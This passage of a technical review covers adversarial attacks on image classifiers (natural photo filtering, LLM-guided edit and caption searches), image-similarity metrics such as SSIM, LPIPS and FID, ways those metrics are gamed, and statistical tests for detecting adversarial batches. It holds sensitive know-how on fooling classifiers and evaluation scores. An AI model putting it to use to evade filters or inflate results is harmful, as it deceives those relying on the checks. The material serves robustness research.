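Selecting images by model error also favours mislabelled images, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. This second effect matters more for counting adversarial examples. Guo measured it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. According to the main relabelling, about 11% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong on 1,892 images, and 61% of those images had a wrong label. Many of the rest showed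 several objects, and often at least one model had named an object that was present.

That left 204 photographs, only about one in 250, of a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models recognised. Both relabellings confirmed a smaller set of 41. Thirty-six models not used in the selection averaged 25% accuracy on those 41 photographs, compared with 79% on the whole validation set, and the best of them reached only 49%.

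Ordinary errors are also getting rarer. Guo found that wrong labels accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 models. Excluding these label errors, AlexNet made real mistakes on roughly 36% of photographs and the best model on 7%, and some of those photographs show several objects.

ImageNet-A did fairly well in this check, presumably because people had chosen its images by hand. One annotator, who saw no model's answers, judged 10% of the labels wrong among the 140 images they could decide on, about the same as for ImageNet. They found another 60 unclear, so the true share across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. If it is about 10%, a model that named every object correctly would score only about 90%, and the best current models have little room to improve their scores.

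### Changing the weather, the background or the material

Attackers often have a particular picture in mind, and if the classifier gets that picture right they have to change something. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, searched for changes that could pass for ordinary photo edits. Their attacker sees only the classifier's confidence scores and may query it at most 100 times per photograph. Each round of the search goes like this:

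1. A multimodal language model, Gemma 4 E4B, receives the photograph, its correct label and the results so far. It proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the object's material or colour.
2. FLUX.2, an image editor that follows written instructions, produces a picture for each proposal.
3. The classifier scores each picture. The attack score is its highest confidence in any wrong class minus its confidence in the correct one, so a score above zero means a misclassification.
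4. The program adds further edits to the best one, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the score rises.

Whenever a picture fools the classifier, Gemma compares it with the original and rejects it if the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible. After a rejection, the search continues with the reason added to its history.

On 1,000 photographs, the attack fooled each of eight classifiers between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time, including ResNet-50 at 94.1%. Successful attacks took only 6 to 14 queries on average. The two highest rates were against networks trained on adversarial images, but those networks were also older designs, so the training may not be the cause. The edited pictures often fooled other models too. Those made against Swin, a transformer, fooled ten other classifiers 53% of the time on average.

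Song and colleagues also reused the successful instructions, unchanged, on 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. Swin misclassified 36.7% of the photographs edited with instructions originally found by attacking it. This figure includes photographs that Swin would have misclassified without the edit, and a Swin model of similar size in Guo's tests misclassified 16% of ordinary validation images. Even so, some everyday edits seem to cause errors across a whole class of objects, not just in one picture.

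It's less certain that the edited pictures look natural and keep their labels. Gemma both proposes the edits and judges them, and the search can keep trying edits until Gemma accepts one. Gemma is supposed to check that the main object survives, but a new background can add a second object that is also an ImageNet class. Song and colleagues partly addressed this by counting an attack as failed if the classifier's answer was a class named in the editing instruction. That doesn't cover things the editor added that the instruction didn't mention. A dog moved to a beach, for instance, could correctly be labeled "seashore". The editor also redraws the picture, so some errors may come from the redrawing and not from the new weather. Running the editor with an instruction that changes nothing would show how many errors the redrawing causes.

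### New pictures from edited captions

In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) search over captions. For image classification, they start from a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and a language model, GPT-6 Luna, proposes ten variants that add another object, change the object's appearance or move it to a new setting. A second language model scores each caption's perplexity, which is low when the wording is predictable, and they discard captions that score 80 or more. An image generator, SDXL, makes pictures from the rest, and they discard any in which an object detector can't find the dragonfly. They then keep the caption of the remaining picture on which ResNet-50 has the highest loss, and add another edit to it in the next round.

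Four ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, averaged 77% accuracy after one round, 49.5% after two and 24% after three, though another comparison in the same paper gives 31.6% for the third round. The third-round images were about as hard as ImageNet-A for eight classifiers not used in the search, which averaged 22.6% on third-round images of ImageNet-A's classes and 27.1% on ImageNet-A. Pictures generated from the plain captions lowered accuracy by no more than one point, so the models weren't failing simply because the images were synthetic.

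The perplexity filter tests whether a sentence reads well, which is a weak check on whether the scene is likely. One of the paper's third-round captions describes a dragonfly "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" and perched on a porcelain teacup. When Sivakumar and colleagues plotted the images by their neural-network features, first-round images lay close to real photographs and later ones moved steadily away. In this search, the attack grew stronger as the pictures became less natural. The pattern doesn't hold for every attack, since ordinary PGD images lay almost on top of the real photographs in the same plot.

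The correct label is less reliable here than in ImageNet-A. Seven people looked at 699 generated images and couldn't see the object in 79 that the detector had passed. Sivakumar and colleagues give the detector's precision as 84%, so about one in six of the images it passed lacked the object. The search probably makes this worse, because it favours high losses and a picture with no visible dragonfly will produce a high loss for "dragonfly". Guo's filters collected bad labels for the same reason.

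A picture can also gain a second correct label. Adding another object lowered accuracy more than the other two kinds of edit. Among the edits that were hardest for all six models used to guide searches, the most common was adding a hot-air balloon, which lowered the accuracy of three further models by an average of 11.9 points. But "balloon" is an ImageNet class, so a model that answers "balloon" for a dog next to a hot-air balloon has correctly named something in the picture, and the scoring still counts the answer as an error.

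### Finding an error and forcing one

Some attackers only need to find an error. For example, someone who wants to get any picture of a banned object past a filter can collect photographs, test them and submit one that the filter misses. ImageNet-A shows that this can work with natural images if the attacker has a large enough pool and some way to test them.

Other attackers have to force an error on a picture they didn't choose. Filtering can't do that, because it discards every photograph the model gets right. The caption search can't either, because it keeps only the original photograph's class. Song and colleagues start from a given photograph, and their success rates are high, but the attacker has to accept a change of background, weather or surface. Against the most resistant of their eight classifiers, the attack failed on 22% of the photographs.

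Forcing a particular wrong label is harder still. If a classifier got 10% of photographs wrong and spread its errors evenly over ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, any given wrong label would turn up about once in 10,000 photographs. Real errors are much less even (Hendrycks and colleagues had to cap the common confusions for this reason), so a few wrong labels are easier to get than this and most are harder. All three collections count any wrong answer as a success, so the success rate for a chosen wrong label can't be higher and would probably be far lower. The easiest natural way to get the answer "balloon" is to add a balloon to the picture, but that would make the answer correct.

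## Automatic measures of image similarity and distribution distance

Asking people whether thousands of images look real is slow and expensive, so many papers on adversarial examples report automatic scores instead. Some scores compare an altered image with its original, some rate a single image, and some compare two sets of images. These roughly match the three meanings of "close to natural": near the source, unsuspicious, and probable. Several popular scores have faults that matter more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones.

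### Comparing an image with its original

Papers often report the L2 norm in another form, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It averages the squared pixel changes and puts the result on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change. The unit is the decibel, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an MSE of 0.0039 and a PSNR of 24.1, so no attack within that budget can score lower.

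Pixel norms can be large even when a change is harmless, as with the shifted photographs described earlier. An extreme case is a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. That is the largest possible change under both L∞ and L2, but the picture still shows the same stripes. For this reason, *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) proposed limiting attacks by SSIM and LPIPS, two scores described below.

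Pixel norms can also be small when a change alters what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. For each of 100 digits, they also had a program find the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and alter the original towards it within a fixed L∞ limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The label changed for 21% of the digits with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, the label changed for 88%.

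This undermines even a mathematical guarantee. Other researchers had proved that one digit classifier kept at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's only 63% of the time on the images altered by a program, and 12% on the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within that limit alters the right answer.

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are far larger than the 16/255 (about 0.06) usual for photographs. But Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, below the roughly 24 that the usual budget allows. They showed that random noise of the same size was invisible, and they cite a pattern within an L∞ budget of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

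A simple formula is unlikely to yield a distance that always puts images people label alike closer together than images they label differently. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, give the formula as

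SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Programs usually compute SSIM in small windows and average the results.

SSIM can distinguish changes that have the same PSNR. For a patch with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, brightening by 0.1 gives an SSIM of about 0.98, adding random noise gives 0.89, and halving the contrast gives 0.80, although the PSNR is 20 in all three cases. SSIM still fails on shifts. For the stripes that moved by one pixel, the covariance is as negative as it can be and SSIM is about −1, the lowest possible value.

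**LPIPS** replaces pixels with the internal activity of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run both images through an existing network, such as the classifier AlexNet, and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
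3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each entry by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over positions and add up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖²

where aₗₚ is the scaled list of activations at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If two activations at one position are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered image, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, that position contributes 0.08. A lower LPIPS means a closer match.

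The weights are fitted to the choices of people who saw a 64 × 64 patch and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the original. Even without fitted weights, AlexNet's activations agreed with people's choices 68.9% of the time across six test sets, compared with 63.2% for L2, 63.1% for SSIM and 50% for guessing. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the network closed about half the gap between L2 and people. Fitting the weights added at most 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs.

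Two features of this experiment limit what LPIPS can show about attacks. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and faults typical of image-generating networks, but no adversarial changes. People also judged which of two patches was closer to a reference, so the weights don't provide a threshold below which a change is invisible. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test in which people saw two patches for a second each and decided whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test generally did well on the other (the correlation was 0.93), but the second test didn't produce a cut-off either. An LPIPS of 0.2 indicates less similarity than 0.1, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the change.

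**TOPIQ** is a later learned score, where higher is better. It weights each local distortion using a network's high-level features, which reflect what objects the picture contains. One version compares an image with its original, and another scores the image alone.

### Scoring a single image

Scores that need no original suit unrestricted attacks, where the original may look quite different or may not exist. The best-known is **NIQE**, the Natural Image Quality Evaluator. It converts an image to brightness values, subtracts the local average from each one and divides by the local spread. In clean photographs, the resulting numbers follow a characteristic bell-like curve, and noise or blur changes its shape. NIQE summarises such shapes across many patches and compares them with a model fitted to clean photographs:

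NIQE = √[(ν − ν₀)ᵀ((Σ + Σ₀)/2)⁻¹(ν − ν₀)]

Here ν and Σ are the mean and covariance of the image's patch features, and ν₀ and Σ₀ are those of the clean photographs. A lower score is better.

NIQE can detect the speckle that a strong pixel attack leaves. But it doesn't use colour, so it gives a purple frog the same score as a green one with the same pattern of brightness, and it doesn't measure whether the scene makes sense.

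Metrics that score one image at a time can also rate generated images above real photographs. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, found that real photographs averaged 0.57 on the single-image version of TOPIQ, while generated images averaged between 0.71 and 0.80. The score favours images that look clean and sharp, and many real photographs don't look that way.

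Matching one statistic of natural images isn't enough to make generated images close to them. In photographs, detail gets weaker as it gets finer, at a fairly regular rate. Lin and colleagues found that one generator's pictures had too little fine detail. Ordinary sharpening to restore the natural rate improved the generator's FID (a score for sets of images) only from about 33.3 to 32.3. Retraining the generator with an extra network, trained to distinguish its output from real pictures, lowered FID to 28.6.

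### Comparing two sets of images

The **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** is the usual score for sets. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to judge image generators. They passed real and generated images through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and took the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer, just before the class scores. They then computed the mean m and covariance matrix C of these features for each set:

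FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If one set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2, FID is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

FID fits a normal distribution to each set of features, using the measured mean and covariance, and takes the squared Wasserstein distance (the version that averages squared distances) between these two distributions rather than between the actual features. Heusel and colleagues used only means and covariances for practical reasons. They showed that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of celebrities, so it responds to many visible faults.

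FID can't distinguish two sets that share a mean and covariance. A fair coin that gives +1 or −1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as does a standard normal variable, so their FID is 0. The total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, because the coin always gives one of two values that the normal variable takes with probability 0. The Wasserstein distance between them is about 0.54.

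Inception features aren't close to normal. *TREND* (2021) measured how heavy their tails are using kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal variable. The average for ImageNet photographs, leaving out zeros, was 28.6. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) showed how badly FID can fail when features aren't normal. He started from noise and adjusted 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a set of 512 real photographs scored a worse 58.6.

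**Kernel distances** avoid fitting a normal distribution. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula for the similarity of two items, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is an average, x and x′ are independent draws from one set, and y and y′ are independent draws from the other. It is zero when items are on average as similar across the sets as within them. Statisticians also use MMD as a hypothesis test.

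The kernel determines which differences the distance detects. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies a cubic kernel to Inception features, so it compares averages of products of up to three features. For the coin and the normal variable, the cubic kernel (xy + 1)³ still gives exactly 0, because both are symmetric and have the same variance. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), gives about 0.044. CMMD uses a Gaussian kernel on features from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. According to *M3-Score* (2026), Jayasumana and colleagues, who introduced CMMD, found that FID could contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when they distorted images, while CMMD behaved consistently.

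**Sliced Wasserstein distance** estimates how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, without solving the full transport problem. With one feature, the distance is easy to calculate by sorting both samples and averaging the gaps between matching positions. For the samples 0, 1, 5 and 1, 2, 3, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.33. With many features, a program projects the data onto many random directions and does this calculation for each one. Chen describes MIND, a recent score of this type that needs fewer images than FID and is harder to fool by matching means and covariances.

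Each of these scores is a single number, and *CADMA* (2026) points out that neither FID nor CMMD shows whether a bad result comes from unrealistic images (poor fidelity) or from a narrow selection of realistic ones (poor diversity). The distinction matters when an attacker submits only misclassified photographs, because the photographs are real but the selection is far from typical.

Four scores try to separate the two. They draw a ball around each image's features, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set:

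- **Precision** is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball.
- **Recall** is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball.
- **Density** counts how many real balls each generated image falls inside, averages the counts and divides by k.
- **Coverage** is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image.

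Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and coverage measure diversity. Density exists because an unusual real image can have a very large ball, and any generated image inside it counts as realistic for precision. Suppose four real images have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k is 2. The ball around 10 has a radius of 9, so a generated image at 15 counts as realistic. It falls inside only that ball, so it adds ½ to the density average, whereas an image at 1.5 falls inside all four balls and adds 2.

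Precision and recall can be applied to adversarial images by treating the altered images as the generated ones. A collection of natural photographs that classifiers get wrong, such as ImageNet-A, would probably have fairly high precision and low recall. An attack that added the same unnatural grain to a wide range of photographs might have low precision.

### Small samples inflate FID

Two random samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean or covariance, and these chance differences increase FID. Suppose there are 2,048 independent features, each with a variance of 1. For two samples of 1,000 images, the expected squared difference between the means is 2 × 2,048/1,000, or about 4.1, although the true distance is zero. Errors in the estimated covariances add more, since a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

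Chen measured how sample size affects Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) by comparing real CIFAR-10 images with other real CIFAR-10 images. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images, but experiments on attacks often use about 1,000.

FID tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer images, so scoring only the successful images is unfair to weak attacks. An attack that succeeds on 300 of 1,000 photographs will tend to have a higher FID than one that succeeds on 900, even if their images are equally realistic. Drawing the same number of images from each attack removes that difference. Reporting the FID between two sets of real images of the same size also helps, since an FID of 30 means little without that baseline.

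The score also depends on the choice of reference photographs. If they are the same photographs that the attacker altered, an attack that changes nothing scores exactly 0, because both sets have the same sampling variation. This is no longer true if failed attempts are dropped from only one set.

FID can rank two generators in the wrong order even when their sample sizes are equal, because the inflation can depend on the images as well as their number (*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, 2026). FID∞ corrects for this by computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) presents better estimators, but shows that for normally distributed features, the number of images needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to the number of features. A few hundred images are therefore still too few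 for 2,048 features.

KID's estimator is unbiased at any sample size, which is why *M3-Score* recommends KID over FID for small medical datasets. An unbiased estimator can still be insensitive, however. Chen found that, with 100 images per set and 100 features, a KID-based test detected a 5% to 25% reduction in spread less than a quarter of the time.

### FID's features come from a classifier

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that Inception-v3 computes its class scores directly from the features FID uses, by multiplying them by fixed weights and adding constants. An attack therefore can't change Inception-v3's answer without changing those features.

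They also showed that FID depends heavily on predicted classes. They selected pictures generated by StyleGAN2, an image generator, so that Inception-v3's top predicted classes occurred as often as they did for real photographs. The individual pictures were no better, but FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets. When they measured the same selections with CLIP features, the distance fell by only about 0.3% to 2%. On photographs of faces, FID was most sensitive to objects such as seat belts and bow ties, because ImageNet has classes for those but none for faces.

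This suggests that if an adversarial attack fools Inception-v3, or a network with similar features, FID may rise because the attack worked, whether or not the images look less real. This is an inference, but a comparison in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits it. The comparison covers seven gradient attacks on 1,000 photographs, all with a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rate is an average over eight models, including ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

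| Attack | Success rate | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | TOPIQ with original (higher is better) | NIQE (lower is better) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 0.741 | 8.3 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 | 0.289 | 0.606 | 13.1 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 25.6 | 0.343 | 0.547 | 23.7 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 26.9 | 0.296 | 0.560 | 10.3 | 76.4 |
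| GRA | 74.7% | 26.6 | 0.262 | 0.522 | 7.9 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 | 0.214 | 0.535 | 7.1 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 0.440 | 6.8 | 143.2 |

FID rises with each increase in attack success, but PSNR, LPIPS and NIQE don't change consistently with it. MDCSMEF makes smaller changes than MI-FGSM and has better LPIPS and NIQE scores, yet its FID is almost twice as high. Of the seven attacks, OPS has the best NIQE score and the worst FID, so how natural it appears depends on the measure.

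The table doesn't prove that fooled features cause the rise in FID. Attacks that transfer well may also change shapes and textures that matter to people, in which case the higher FID would reflect a real loss of realism. TOPIQ, which compares each image with its original, also worsens with success at most steps, but it relies on network features too, so it can't show which explanation is right. Dai and colleagues tested neither explanation. A test could use images from the same attack with similar pixel changes, and compare equal numbers of those that fooled Inception-v3 and those that didn't. If the first group had a much higher FID but people found both groups equally realistic, the extra distance would reflect attack success.

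The same doubt applies to the high FID of ImageNet-A. Another ImageNet classifier had misclassified all of its pictures, so their features were likely to be unusual even though nobody had altered them.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 scores for 41 image generators with the judgements of more than 1,000 people, who decided whether individual pictures were real or generated. No existing score closely matched the human results, and FID often ranked generators wrongly. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, removed most of the disagreement.

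These were ordinary generated images, not attacks. An attack that transfers to DINOv2 could distort its features too. The features should come from a network that was not used to make the images. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) applies this rule to image generators. It reports distances based on Inception-v3, DINOv2 and CLIP, and treats the CLIP result as more independent when the generator works with DINOv2 features.

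### Attacks on the measures themselves

An attacker can optimise against a similarity score as they can against a classifier. LPIPS has a gradient with respect to every pixel, so PGD can use tiny pixel changes to give two nearly identical images a high LPIPS distance. The attacker can also search for visible changes that keep LPIPS low. The second attack matters more here because it would make an obvious alteration look subtle in a table of results. Chen's noise images had a better FID than real photographs, which shows that scores comparing sets of images can also be misleading.

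This can happen without any intent to deceive, if researchers build a score into the attack and then report that score as evidence of quality. DASH, the attack by Nafi and colleagues, combines the outputs of ten existing attacks. It learns how much weight to give each one by minimising

1.3 × (confidence in the correct class) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM)

Against one CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH reached an SSIM of 94.4 out of 100, compared with 83.2 for AdvAD, an earlier attack. This comparison is biased towards DASH, which optimised SSIM directly. DASH also had better LPIPS and FID scores, which are stronger evidence because it didn't optimise either measure. These scores aren't fully independent of SSIM, though, since a change that preserves local contrast and pattern often improves several scores together.

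Researchers have tried to make learned scores harder to attack. Dai and colleagues mention that LPIPS has been attacked directly and that there is a more robust version, R-LPIPS. Its developers used adversarial training, which means they trained the network to match human judgements even on images altered to mislead it. As with classifiers, this protects against the kinds of attack used in training but gives no general guarantee.

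LipSim, a later score, guarantees that changing an image moves its features in the network by no more than the size of the change, measured by L2. If an attacker changes the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.5, the distance between features can't change by more than 0.5, whatever direction the attacker chooses.

If a score is guaranteed not to change much under any small pixel change, it also can't change much when a small change turns a 3 into a 5. This limitation follows from the work of Tramèr and colleagues. To respond strongly to such changes, a score needs to be sensitive in some directions and stable in others, and the pixel norm doesn't identify which directions matter to people.

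### What the scores can establish

A score that compares an image with its original can support the claim that an attack stayed close to its source. Pixel norms are the most secure of these measures because they don't rely on a network that an attacker could fool, but they measure closeness in pixels, not appearance. SSIM and LPIPS account for appearance better. None of these measures can show that a large change looks unnatural, as in the example of the repainted wall. To show that people don't notice a change, a researcher has to ask them. The scores agree only partly with human ratings of adversarial images.

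NIQE and other single-image scores are useful for finding noise, blur and similar faults when there is no original to compare against. They don't measure whether a picture's content is plausible, so a sharp, clean picture of a dragonfly surrounded by tiny planets could score well.

With large enough samples, FID, kernel distances and sliced Wasserstein distance can show that two sets of images differ in the chosen features, but not which images are responsible or whether anyone would notice. They also don't account for which original each altered image came from. If an attacker swapped all the cat photographs in a set with the dog photographs, FID would be 0 because the set would contain the same images. Precision and density give a better idea of whether individual images fall within the range of real ones, but they depend on the same features.

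A low distance between sets of images doesn't show that their distributions are the same. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) describes sets of generated images that had very similar FID scores and that people couldn't tell apart, but trained classifiers separated them easily. In another comparison, classifiers struggled to distinguish images from two generators with clearly different FID scores (2.91 and 1.81).

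Reporting several scores helps most when they have different weaknesses. LPIPS, TOPIQ and FID all commonly use networks trained on ImageNet, so one attack could distort all three. PSNR and NIQE don't use such networks, but PSNR can miss that an object has been swapped, and NIQE can miss an unnatural color, such as a purple frog's.

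## Statistical tests that compare adversarial and natural images

The measured distance between two sets of natural photographs is rarely zero because random samples differ by chance. A two-sample test checks whether the distance between adversarial and natural images is larger than chance would usually produce. The test can therefore provide evidence against a claim that adversarial images are "close to the natural distribution."

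### How a two-sample test works

The test begins with a null hypothesis, which is that the natural images and the suspect images come from the same distribution. If so, it makes no difference which images carry the label "suspect", and shuffling the labels should give similar distances. A permutation test uses this as follows:

1. Compute a distance between the two sets, such as the kernel distance MMD.
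2. Pool all the images, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Find the share of all these distances, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value. If it is no more than a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, reject the null hypothesis.

Suppose four natural images have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four suspect images have brightness 5, 6, 7 and 8. The means differ by 4. There are 70 ways to split the eight images into a natural set and a suspect set of four each, and only two give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three images in each set (1, 2, 3 versus 4, 5, 6), the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The test no longer rejects at the usual 0.05 level, even though the two sets still don't overlap.

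A false alarm occurs when the test rejects a set of natural images. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens at most 5% of the time, whichever distance the tester chooses, as long as the images are independent draws. Power, the probability of rejecting when the distributions differ, depends on the distance, the number of images and the attack. A rejection is therefore good evidence of a difference, but a failure to reject may only mean that the test had low power.

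### Early tests and a missed attack

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to handwritten digits from MNIST, Android apps and medical measurements. For each sample size, the researchers ran the test on 200 random samples and counted an attack as detected only if the test found a difference all 200 times. Often 50 adversarial examples were enough, including for a one-step gradient attack on digits with a budget of 0.275, much larger than the 8/255 to 16/255 (about 0.03 to 0.06) usual for photographs. An attack that changed about 20 pixels per digit required 100 examples, or 50 when each class was tested separately. The test on the whole dataset missed an attack on decision trees even with 500 examples, probably because that attack changed only about one pixel per digit.

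Unaltered test digits had a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of 0.105 from the training digits. The gradient attack raised this to 0.281 with a budget of 0.07 and to 0.603 with a budget of 0.275. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306 and blurring them gave 1.021, although neither change was designed to fool a classifier, so a large MMD shows that the digits were changed but not necessarily by an attack.

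Later in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that the MMD test missed a stronger attack. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and identified three problems with the earlier tests:

- They used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, which measures the similarity of images poorly.
- Nobody had tuned the kernel's width, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
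- They assumed that adversarial images are independent of one another.

The first two problems explain the missed attacks. Gao and colleagues replaced the kernel with one that also compares features from a trained classifier. They tuned this kernel on part of the data and ran the test on the rest. On sets of 500 images, the new test detected six kinds of attack more often than the earlier tests did.

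Dependence between images causes the opposite error, false alarms. If an attacker makes four versions of each photograph, the suspect set contains clusters of near-copies. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, so the original distance looks unusually large even if the images are otherwise typical. Gao and colleagues corrected for this with the wild bootstrap, which estimates chance variation using correlated random weights instead of shuffling.

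The new features come from a classifier, so the test, like FID, may detect little more than the attack's effect on the classifier. The test is still valid, because two sets of images with the same distribution would also have the same distribution of features. It also worked when Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and took the features from ResNet-34, which they attributed to transfer.

They then tested an attack designed to keep the test statistic low as well. It fooled ResNet-18 only 61% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, give a reason to expect such a loss. The success rate sets a minimum for the total variation from the natural distribution, so an attacker who moves closer to that distribution must eventually give up some success. However, their detector measures MMD on a finite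 batch, and a low MMD doesn't guarantee a low total variation. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, also warn that a stronger attack may be easier to detect. When a detector is present, they count avoiding detection as part of the attack's success.

### Judging one image or a batch

A difference that is nearly useless for judging one image can be obvious in a batch. Suppose that attack images have a KL divergence of 0.125 nats from natural ones, and that a detector receives one image, which is equally likely to be either kind. Pinsker's inequality says that

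total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

so the total variation is at most √0.0625, or 0.25. With equal odds, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2, which is at most 62.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

KL divergences add up for independent images, so a batch of 16 images, all natural or all attacked, has a divergence of 16 × 0.125 = 2 nats. The inequality now limits total variation to 1, which no longer rules out perfect detection but doesn't guarantee it. The last column below gives the best possible accuracy in one simple case, where the attack shifts a single normally distributed feature by half a standard deviation, producing a divergence of exactly 0.125 nats per image.

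| Images in batch | KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit on accuracy | Best accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 75% | 69.1% |
| 16 | 2 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 64 | 8 | 100% | 97.7% |

An attack this close to natural images could fool a classifier with a 10% error rate at most about 28% of the time, given the earlier minimum for KL divergence. The best possible detector would do much better against an attack that succeeds 90% of the time, though it might need to know the correct labels.

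*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how power grows with batch size. On a CIFAR-10 classifier attacked using PGD with a budget of 4/255, the test by Gao and colleagues detected 29% of batches of 10 images and 83% of batches of 50. Zhou and colleagues replaced MMD with two other statistics. One compares how widely the classifier's features spread within each set. The other adds random noise to each image and compares how much the features vary in response. The first statistic alone and a test combining both each detected every batch of 10.

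The combined test still detected about 80% of batches of 50 images when the attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, about half the change in the panda image. Detection therefore shows that the distributions differ, but not that a person would see the difference. The test uses features and averages over many images, whereas a viewer would normally judge them one at a time.

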